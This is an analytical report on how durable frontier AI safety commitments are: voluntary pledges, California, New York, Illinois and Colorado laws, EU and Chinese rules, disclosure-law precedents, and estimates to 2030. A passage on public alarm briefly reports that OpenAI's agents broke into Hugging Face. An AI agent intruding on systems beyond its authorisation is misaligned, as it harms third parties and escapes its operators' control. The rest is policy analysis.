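On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. On October 4, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. As of early December, no auditor's findings under the accord appear to be public.

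The accord is the third large set of promises in just over three years. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing before release and protection of unreleased model weights. Nine more companies joined later. The companies meant these commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since a company could have had good security and published nothing about it. But outsiders still couldn't check whether such a company had kept its promise, so the promise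 gave them little assurance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in March 2026, more than a year after the deadline. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the quality of 12 frameworks and gave none more than 35%.

The Seoul signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic's third policy is hard to reconcile with this promise. The company could reply that each signatory was free to choose its own thresholds and to take rivals' models into account when doing so. OpenAI would need a similar reply if it used its competitor clause.

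The 2026 accord improves on both earlier sets in one way, by calling for an auditor. That will matter only if the auditor is independent and publishes something.

### What makes a pledge last

Cost explains much of this record. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological weapons, which it had found it could run at reasonable cost, but turned the higher and much harder security level into a recommendation for the whole industry. Companies have also done better at publishing documents than at protecting model weights. Publishing costs less, but it is also easier to see, so cost may not be the only reason.

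Rivals' conduct can lead a company to abandon a safety pledge or to make one. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge because of what its rivals were doing, and OpenAI's competitor clause reflects the same worry. But Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators within days, when refusing would have looked bad. Matching is easiest when a promise demands little, and neither company has yet had to keep this promise while the other broke it.

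Staff can hold a company to its pledges if they know what it is doing. Anthropic says its policy led its teams to build better filters, and employees can report violations anonymously. But in July 2026, citing sensitive information and its growth, the company narrowed its guarantee of access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Business customers also have an obvious interest in agents that do not break into other companies, but no customer is publicly known to have made a laboratory keep a pledge.

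A law can make a pledge harder to break quietly. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain material changes, and the EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office a framework it can question. But companies can choose which promises to include in the documents these rules cover. Anthropic addresses SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If California accepts that division, Anthropic can weaken the voluntary policy without justifying the change to the state, as long as the compliance document stays the same.

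## Whether lighter transparency laws last longer than stricter ones

Across the wider record, a light design seems to help a frontier bill get signed, but there is much less evidence that it helps the law survive afterwards. California and Colorado do fit the view that lighter laws last longer. California's SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report, has kept its dates and its text, while Colorado's much stricter act never took effect.

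### Nine cases compared

A light rule here mainly requires disclosure, while a strict rule can make a company change its product or keep it off the market. The gap is the time from a rule's signature or publication to the date it first applies, except in the EU, where it starts from the AI Act's entry into force. The last column gives the results on the four tests of durability.

| Case | Strictness | Firms burdened | Gap | Main opponents | In force; dates; content; enforcement |
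|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Strict | A handful | Never applied | Most large developers; Governor Newsom | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California) | Light | A handful | 3 months | Andreessen Horowitz; some trade groups | Yes; held; held; no public case |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Strict as passed, fairly light as amended | A handful | 3 months at first, now about 12 | Governor Hochul, over the first text; Leading the Future | Signed, not yet applied; moved; weakened; too early |
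| SB 315 (Illinois) | Disclosure plus audits | A handful | 6 months; 18 for audits | Little visible; unanimous House vote | Signed, not yet applied; unchanged; unchanged; too early |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Strict | Thousands | 20 months at first, later 25 | Business groups; Governor Polis; xAI; Justice Department | Repealed; missed; replaced; never |
| HB 286 (Utah) | Light | A handful | Never applied | The White House | Never passed |
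| EU high-risk duties | Strict | Very many, in most industries | 24 months at first, now 40 | European companies; several governments | Still law, not yet applied; missed; somewhat weakened; too early |
| EU GPAI duties | Moderate; strict for the most capable models | Dozens; 5 to 15 for the safety duties | 12 months; 24 for fines | Meta; some European companies; US government | Yes; held; held; information requests, no fines |
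| China's generative AI measures | Strict on content, light on catastrophic risk | Providers of more than 1,200 services | 1 month | Companies and scholars, over the draft | Yes; held; held since July 2023; registration and some penalties |

Only SB 53, the EU's GPAI duties and China's measures, three of the nine, have begun to apply. All three started on time and their text has not changed, although the EU and Chinese rules are stricter than SB 53. The European Commission can recall a model, and Chinese regulators can order a service offline. Utah's HB 286, which closely resembled SB 53, never became law. Strictness alone is therefore a poor guide to which of these rules took effect and lasted.

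### Cost, company support and later duties

Lighter laws may last longer because companies have less reason to fight a law that requires little of them. The best evidence is that Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. Hochul also insisted on lighter duties before signing the RAISE Act.

However, a low cost does not win over opponents who object to states regulating AI developers at all. In Utah, a White House official reportedly told HB 286's sponsor that no change to the bill would be enough.

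The argument's next premise is that large firms will defend a law they already obey. Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53, so the law required little new work from them and made their rivals publish too. Older disclosure laws give this premise some support. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) studied six American disclosure policies, including one proposal that failed, and found that policies improved more in scope, accuracy and use when some of the companies that had to disclose also benefited. For example, city banks that had become good at lending to riskier borrowers sometimes supported the law that made banks publish their lending records.

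But a company can accept a law without defending it. A developer content to publish its framework under California law would probably be just as content to do so under a federal law. Two technology trade groups supported the June 2026 federal draft, which combined similar disclosure duties with a bar on many state laws.

Supporters of light laws also hope that disclosure will lead to stronger duties. That happened with American mortgage lending. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45, made banks report the number and value of their loans in each neighborhood but did not make them lend differently. Two years later, Congress required banks to meet the credit needs of the communities they served, and let regulators consider a bank's lending record when it asked to merge. In 1989 Congress required banks to report applications as well as loans, along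 with each applicant's race, sex and income.

Community groups used these figures to negotiate agreements with banks. Fung and colleagues report that banks committed $8.8 billion to these agreements between 1977 and 1991 and more than $1.09 trillion between 1992 and 2000. Disclosure does not explain all of the increase, because a wave of bank mergers in the same period gave regulators and community groups more chances to demand commitments.

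Frontier AI laws have begun to get stricter in a similar way. Illinois added audits to California's design, and California has since passed rules for AI auditors. But mortgage disclosure took 14 years to reach its stronger form, and organized groups pushed for each step. A law can also last without expanding as its sponsors hoped. Patashnik and Zelizer call Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, a tremendous political success, but note that it did not expand to other groups as some of its sponsors had wanted.

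### Too few defenders

Disclosure laws usually start with a political weakness. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom Fung and colleagues quote, pointed out that opponents have a strong incentive to organize when a policy puts its costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits across the public. SB 53 is an extreme case because a few laboratories bear the costs and the people it spares from a catastrophe cannot know who they are.

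*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) followed reforms of this kind after they passed, in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline regulation. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) summarizes the book as finding that reforms last best when they change institutions or the way policy is made.

Airline deregulation was hard to reverse. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes, and it later abolished the agency that had set them. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs and new companies entered the market, so going back would have meant reorganizing the whole industry. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but Congress could still create new ones and lobbyists still had reasons to ask for them. Congress added many tax breaks over the following years.

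In this respect SB 53 looks more like the tax reform. Developers did not have to reorganize their businesses to comply, and they would lose little if California repealed the law.

A law can also create supporters it did not have when it passed. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes two ways this happens. Policies give groups resources and incentives to organize, and they give people information that shapes how they understand their interests. Theda Skocpol's history of early American social policy, one of the books Pierson reviewed, gives examples of both. Generous pensions for Civil War veterans helped a veterans' organization grow, and it then lobbied for larger pensions. But corruption in the pension system made many reformers wary of creating pensions for everyone else, so a policy can create opponents as well. *When Effect Becomes Cause* describes the existing research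 as mostly anecdotal, so these mechanisms are more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting which laws will last.

If Pierson is right, some of the stricter additions to SB 53's design may make a law more durable. Illinois will require developers to pay for yearly audits, which will give audit firms a reason to defend the requirement. New York will have an office with its own staff, funded by developers' fees. SB 53 gives some employees legal protection, but no industry depends on it for income. The additions also cost developers more, which gives them more reason to seek repeal. Neither state's requirements have started yet, so it is too early to know which effect will be larger.

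When no organized group defends a law, politicians can, but they leave office. In *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, Kamarck observes that leaders are often out of power by the time their reforms produce results. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the month California's first summary of AI incidents is due.

### Easy replacement and little effect

A federal disclosure law could replace SB 53 without much public protest, because Congress could say that Americans would still get the same information. Congress would find it harder to say that such a law was equivalent to a state ban on dangerous releases. Food labels are a partial precedent. In 1990, food processors joined health groups in supporting national nutrition labels, partly to avoid conflicting state requirements. After industry lobbying, Congress exempted restaurants and fast food and made labels voluntary for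 fresh meat.

But Congress can override strict state laws too. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its act and blocked the laws on frontier models. A light law may be easier to replace, but there is no example of this yet because every federal attempt has failed.

Lighter laws are also more exposed to the First Amendment argument against compelled speech, because most of what they require is speech. But xAI sued over Colorado's stricter act, and no developer appears to have brought a similar case against California's lighter SB 53 by early December 2026.

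Another objection is that a law may last because it changes so little that nobody bothers to remove it. American union disclosure roughly fits this pattern. Since 1959, unions have had to publish their finances so that members can detect corruption. Fung and colleagues found that the law had barely improved in 40 years. In 1997 the Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests for the reports from all sources, although the law covered 13 million union members. In 2000, federal auditors estimated that a quarter of unions were delinquent in their reporting.

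The union law would do well on the first three tests of durability, which is a reason not to treat them as a measure of success. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) later examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that the information was often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

SB 53 could end up the same way. Companies describe their safety practices in their own terms, so readers may struggle to compare one framework with another. Fung and colleagues think a disclosure policy needs comparable information, among other things, to last and improve. But SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months, and the GPAI duties show that a frontier rule can give a regulator serious powers without being delayed.

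### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The US Congress responded in 1986 with a law on chemical emergencies that included a small disclosure requirement. Manufacturers that used large quantities of listed toxic chemicals had to report every year how much of each chemical each factory released into the air, water and land. These reports form the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

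The inventory began with little support in government or industry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to run it, considered it burdensome paperwork. Manufacturers got the list of chemicals kept short and won the right to estimate their releases. The reports gave total pounds, which are a poor measure of danger because one chemical can be far more toxic per pound than another.

The published figures still had a larger effect than the law's supporters had expected. Monsanto and 3M promised large cuts, and journalists and community groups ranked the worst factories. According to EPA data that Fung and colleagues cite, reported releases of the listed chemicals fell by 45.5% between 1988 and 1999. The real decline is less certain, because companies could change their estimating methods without notice and nobody audited the figures systematically.

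By 2002 the requirement had also grown to cover power plants and mines, and the number of chemicals on the list had more than doubled. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the priority the Clinton administration gave the expansion, to strong national environmental groups, and to the internet, which let people look up factories near their homes.

A later administration tried to shrink it. In December 2006, the agency let more facilities file a short form that omits the details of their releases. According to EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*, a facility could use the short form for most chemicals if it handled no more than 5,000 pounds of the chemical as waste in a year and released no more than 2,000 of those pounds. The previous limit was 500 pounds in total. A factory that handled 4,000 pounds and released 1,500 of them into a river would no longer have to give the details.

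The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, criticized the change. It found that about 3,500 facilities could replace nearly 22,200 detailed reports, about a quarter of all the reports, with short forms, but would not save significantly by doing so. The attorneys general of 12 states and the EPA's own Science Advisory Board also warned that the public would lose useful information, according to EHS Today's *GAO*.

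The weaker reporting requirements lasted a little over two years. Congress canceled them in March 2009, a few months after Democrats won the presidency and larger majorities. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) had suggested that Congress consider doing so. Senator Frank Lautenberg, one of the inventory's supporters in 1986, wrote the provision, according to Crowell & Moring's *Congress Tightens Toxics Release Inventory Reporting for 2008 Chemical Data* (2009).

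The inventory is good evidence that a light disclosure law can last and grow, but its light design was not enough by itself. The law survived the 2006 attack because states, scientists, federal auditors and a senator defended it. By then it had been producing information for about two decades, so its defenders could show what the public would lose. SB 53 has so far produced very little information that the public would miss.

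A similar program, which also requires only disclosure, is now much less secure. Under it, more than 8,000 American facilities must report their greenhouse gas emissions. In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of sources, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). It has since postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports twice, from March 2026 to March 2027. In October 2026, two environmental groups sued over the second delay, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026).

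Many of the companies that file the reports asked the EPA to keep at least part of the program. According to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), they use the data to comply with foreign laws and to show that their products have low emissions. Their support may have slowed the repeal, which was still not final in late October, but it did not prevent the proposal or the delays. Similarly, support from Anthropic or OpenAI may not be enough to save a disclosure law from a hostile government.

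In one week of February 2026, the EPA expanded one disclosure program and delayed another. On February 23 it added a "forever chemical" to its toxics inventory, the 206th since 2019 (Borst 2026, *EPA adds 'forever chemical' to reporting requirements*). On February 25 it announced the first delay to greenhouse gas reporting. Both programs require only disclosure, but a 2019 statute adds forever chemicals to the inventory automatically once certain official findings exist, such as a final toxicity value. The detailed greenhouse gas duties are in regulations that the agency can rewrite. This legal difference explains only part of the contrast, because climate policy is also more divisive than toxic waste. It still suggests that a duty written into a statute is safer than one an agency controls, however light or strict the duty is.

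### Narrow reach, early dates and public alarm

The number of firms a rule affects explains some cases better than its strictness does. Lawmakers delayed Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties, which covered firms across the economy. They did not delay SB 53 or the EU's safety duties for the most capable models, both of which affect only a few developers.

Colorado's replacement law is much lighter than the 2024 act but still covers many businesses, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked for more time to comply with it. Yet SB 1047 and HB 286 were narrow and never became law, while China's measures cover many services and have lasted. A narrow law gives fewer companies a reason to object, but one governor or a few White House officials can still stop it.

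The three rules that now apply also started within about a year of adoption. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties had gaps of 20 and 24 months, which gave opponents time to organize. But lawmakers allow more time for duties that are harder to meet, so a long gap may reflect a law's difficulty rather than cause its failure. The EU also kept the original date for the Commission's power to fine GPAI developers, although that power had the same 24-month gap as the high-risk duties. In New York, the RAISE Act's first text would have applied after only about three months, and Hochul still had it rewritten.

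Public alarm after an incident helped create several of the older disclosure systems, including the toxics inventory. It cannot explain why the frontier laws passed or why the GPAI dates held, because the largest known incidents became public too late. By the time OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, all three state frontier laws had been signed and EU lawmakers had approved the Omnibus. The incidents may help protect the rules now. They probably made it easier for Newsom to sign California's auditor laws in September, and they gave the Commission an early reason to use its new powers. But Fung and colleagues warn that support for disclosure tends to fade with the crisis that produced it.

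Nine cases over a few years are too few to separate these causes, especially since two never became law and four others have never applied. SB 53 is light, narrow and quick to start, while Colorado's act was strict, broad and slow, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The cases are also not independent, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's text and the two sets of EU duties belong to the same statute. Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 comes closest to isolating strictness, but it shows whether a governor would sign a bill, not how long the law would last.

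## Which commitments are likely to survive to 2030

Forecasters have made few predictions about how long frontier AI rules will last. Most forecasting questions are about whether Congress will pass a new law by a certain date, and only a handful of people answered some of them. Any estimate for 2030 therefore has to be based mainly on who could change each rule and when they will have the chance.

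### What forecasters have predicted

In March 2026, users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, put the chance of federal AI preemption passing by January 3, 2027 at 24% (*Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, 2025). About 13 people had traded on the question. A law that preempts only some AI rules would count, so even Lori Trahan's proposed floor would probably qualify.

Manifold's *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025) covers a much broader ban at any time before 2030. It stood at 34% in December 2025, with about five traders. Both figures date from before Democrats won Congress, so they are probably too high now. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* (2025) stood at 50%, but it apparently had only one trader, and 50% is the site's usual starting price.

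Other prediction markets cover whether the federal government will adopt its own AI rules. A contract on the exchange Kalshi stood at 32% in March 2026, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, which does not report the number of traders. To count, a law would have to restrict AI products, for example by banning them or limiting how companies train them, so a federal copy of SB 53 might not qualify. A Polymarket contract on an AI safety bill in 2026 stood at 30% in May, according to the tracking site Orrery. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, where an executive order would also count, stood at 26% that month with about 34 traders.

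In September 2025, 104 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. That figure appears beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025).

The most useful expert survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), conducted in May and June 2026. Experts estimated when the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

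No public forecast seems to cover a second delay to the EU's high-risk duties, the start of New York's or Illinois's law, or how long any company pledge will last. The nearest EU question, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025), concerned enforcement. In November 2025, 85 forecasters gave a 35% chance that the Commission would designate a model as posing systemic risk by the end of that year.

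There is even less forecasting evidence on China. Metaculus' *How many of the following countries will enact a comprehensive national-level AI* (2025) runs to 2030 but had no forecasters. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025) covered binding measures taking effect that year, but RAND suspended it. China's labelling rule, which took effect that September, would apparently have met the question's conditions. The law firm Bird & Bird says a unified AI law may take years but gives no numerical estimate.

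### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that have already resolved were mostly right, but many of the questions were easy by the end. The crowd gave a 1% chance on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which asked about 2025, and Congress passed no qualifying legislation. Metaculus's 19 forecasters gave the ten-year moratorium a 0.1% chance, but that figure dates from after the Senate had removed it. The 3% forecast on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) had not changed for a month and probably also dates from after the removal.

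Forecasters also did well on two questions about the EU AI Act. A group of 92 was 99% sure that the Act would regulate foundation models, which it does (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, 2023). Another 55 were only nine days off in predicting when the EU would pass it (PhilippSchoenegger, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, 2021).

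New York's RAISE Act was harder to forecast. On Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), the crowd gave it a 58.8% chance of becoming law by February 7, 2026, after the estimate rose almost 28 points in one day. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. The forecast favored the correct outcome, but the question did not cover how much of the bill would be rewritten at her request before she signed it, which mattered most for durability.

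Some written predictions were more accurate on content. A contributor to Just Security expected the 2026 debate to shift from preempting state laws without replacing them to preempting them with a federal framework, and the White House and Congress both moved in that direction. The Institute for Law & AI has also been right so far. It thought a moratorium was unlikely to get into the 2025 defense bill and that the broader push for preemption would most likely fail, though it still saw a chance of success.

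### The decisions ahead

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect; Illinois's registration and whistleblower rules begin |
| January 3, 2027 | The new Congress begins, and unpassed bills die |
| December 2, 2027 | The EU's high-risk duties begin for listed uses |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin |
| March 2028 | China's next National People's Congress begins its five-year term; its legislative plan should follow |
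| August 2, 2028 | The EU's high-risk duties begin for regulated products; the Commission's first reviews of the AI Act are due |
| November 7, 2028 | Americans elect a president and Congress, who take office in January 2029 |
| June 2029 | Europeans elect a new Parliament, and a new Commission follows |
| August 2, 2029 | The Commission's review of the whole AI Act is due |

The review dates come from the 2024 Act. The 2028 reviews cover the list of high-risk uses, the transparency rules, supervision and the AI Office, and the 2029 review could recommend changes to any part of the Act. The date of China's next legislative plan is less certain. The current legislature published its plan in September 2023, about six months into its term, so the next plan will probably appear in the second half of 2028.

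### Why the dates matter more than an average

A rule with a constant 10% chance of repeal each year has a 73% chance of lasting three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a 66% chance of lasting four. So even a rule that is fairly safe in any one year has about a one-in-three chance of being repealed within four years.

In practice, the risk is rarely the same every year. Suppose another rule has a 25% risk in 2027, when companies must start obeying it, and a 2% risk in each of the next two years. Its chance of lasting all three years is 72%, almost the same as the first rule's. But if both rules survive 2027, the first has an 81% chance of lasting the remaining two years, compared with 96% for the second.

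The EU's high-risk duties resemble the second rule, because companies have the strongest reason to ask for a delay just before December 2027. American state laws are most at risk during the next Congress, when a Democratic majority and President Trump could each want something from a deal, and again from January 2029, when one party might hold the presidency and both houses. A quiet 2028 would be weak evidence of how a state law would fare in 2029.

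Some dates come too late to have much effect by 2030. If the Commission proposed a repeal on the day its 2029 review is due, and the proposal moved as fast as the Digital Omnibus did, the repeal would take effect in April 2030.

### Estimates for each commitment

The ranges below are original judgments, not published forecasts, of the chance that a duty will bind companies on January 1, 2030, at roughly its present strength. State duties and state statutes have separate estimates because Congress could replace a state duty with an equal federal one, in which case the duty would survive but the state statute would not. For the Chinese general law, the range is the chance that China adopts one by that date.

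| Commitment | Duty survives | Present law or rule survives | Event that would change the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks (US) | 85–90% | 70–80% | A federal law with a ceiling |
| Incident reporting (US) | 90–95% | 70–80% | A federal reporting law |
| Independent audits (US) | 65–80% | 55–70% | A change to Illinois's act in 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection (US) | 85–95% | 80–90% | A moratorium on nearly all state AI laws |
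| EU systemic-risk duties | 85–95% | Same | A Commission proposal to reopen them |
| EU high-risk duties | 75–85% | Same | Late technical standards in 2027 |
| China's registration and labelling rules | 90–97% | 60–75% | A broader law or regulation that absorbs them |
| Chinese general AI law | 30–45% | Not applicable | An AI bill in the State Council's yearly list |
| Voluntary pause commitments | 15–30% | Not applicable | A rival's release of a dangerous model with weak safeguards |

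**Frameworks and incident reports.** Three states require frameworks, and large developers already write them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) named transparency rules as one place Congress could start, though it also saw value in letting states experiment first. The duty would probably disappear only if Congress passed a moratorium without a replacement or courts ruled that requiring a framework was compelled speech. California's statute is less secure because a deal in Congress could replace it with a national version. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) argues that the pressure to centralize authority outlasted the moratorium.

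Incident reporting is somewhat less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, and political support for it is growing. Democrats and outside groups have put AI companies' disclosure of incidents on their oversight agenda for the new Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. House members from both parties have started an AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of major failures. This makes a federal reporting law more likely, which would help the reporting duty survive but could displace the state statutes.

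**Audits and whistleblowers.** Audits are the least secure of the American duties because only Illinois requires them and no company has had to undergo one. Developers have all of 2027 to ask for changes. But even with a one-year delay, audits could begin in January 2029, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. Whistleblower protection places little burden on developers unless they punish someone. The FRONTIER Act's July text would bar states from adding duties on a list of subjects, and whistleblower protection is not on that list, though a developer could argue that it counts as part of disclosure.

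The EU's systemic-risk duties already apply, the Commission has started using its powers, and only the Commission can propose their repeal. A higher computation threshold is quite possible before 2030, but the duties would survive in substance if it still covered the leading developers. Enforcement is harder to predict. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey saw the Commission's new powers as the earliest plausible way for a government to restrict a model's release. Others expected companies to hold back dangerous models themselves, which would leave governments with less reason to act.

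The high-risk duties have a 60–75% chance of starting on time for listed uses. One reason for doubt is that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their regulators by June 2026, according to Forkast, a news site. The duties are more likely to apply by 2030, because a second delay as long as the first would move the start only to April 2029. Lawmakers would have to repeal the duties or postpone them by more than two years to keep them from applying by 2030, though they could also weaken the duties so much that the start date hardly mattered.

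China's registration and labelling duties help the Party control published content, and no likely change of leadership would end that control. These duties are more durable than the present rules because the government could move them into a stronger regulation or a general law.

China still has time to pass a general AI law before 2030. The Standing Committee usually takes 6 to 14 months to pass a bill, so one submitted by late 2028 could pass in time. But the government has promised the law since 2023 without publishing a draft. Caixin reported that officials most recently promised it at press conferences on the five-year plan for 2026–2030. They have until the end of 2030 to keep that promise within the plan period. They also promised faster legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and those narrower laws could make the general one seem less urgent.

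**Pauses.** The estimate covers whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's current written commitments to pause will survive to 2030 without being weakened further. Anthropic's original promise to pause lasted 29 months, which is shorter than the period covered here. Both companies may well pause some training again before 2030, as they did in 2026, but probably in response to a failure and on terms they choose at the time.

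### Events that would move several estimates

A serious accident is the most likely event that could change many of these estimates at once. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happens, the median estimate was a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, which is a rough figure because it combines two medians.

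Other experts sound more worried, partly because they define disaster differently. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts gave most of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years. Their definition of catastrophe included civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, which people could dispute for years after it happened.

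An accident would probably raise the chances of audits and incident reporting by ten percentage points or more. It could also make the state statutes less likely to survive, because Congress might pass a strong national law. If the developer had followed its published framework, legislators would have reason to doubt that publishing plans is enough and might also require approval before release.

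Most foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations expected an accident to bring governments' rules closer together. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 70% expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have little effect. The survey had 362 responses, mostly from people in North America. Brandt and Segal's shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls an accident the "most likely trigger for change". That overstates the result, because the survey asked what an accident would do, not whether one was likelier than other triggers.

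A sharp lead by one country would have less predictable effects. If China moved well ahead, American developers would have a stronger case against audits, and Congress might accept a lighter national standard. If the United States moved well ahead, the argument that regulation could lose it the race would weaken, but the government might protect its leading companies more aggressively from EU enforcement. The EU's systemic-risk duties would then depend on whether the Commission was willing to restrict models that European firms could not easily replace. China would be more likely to postpone its general law if it were behind.

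A binding agreement between the United States and China is the least likely of the three. In August 2025, 22 forecasters gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. A month earlier, the figure was 19% in Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). These forecasts are more than a year old and come from a small number of people.

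Such an agreement would help audits and incident reporting most, because the two governments would need to know what their laboratories were doing to check each other's promises. China would need binding rules on developing frontier models, which it could adopt through a State Council regulation without waiting for a general law. In the United States, a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting and would override conflicting state laws. If developers trusted the agreement's inspections, they would also have less reason to abandon a pause for fear that a foreign rival might continue.
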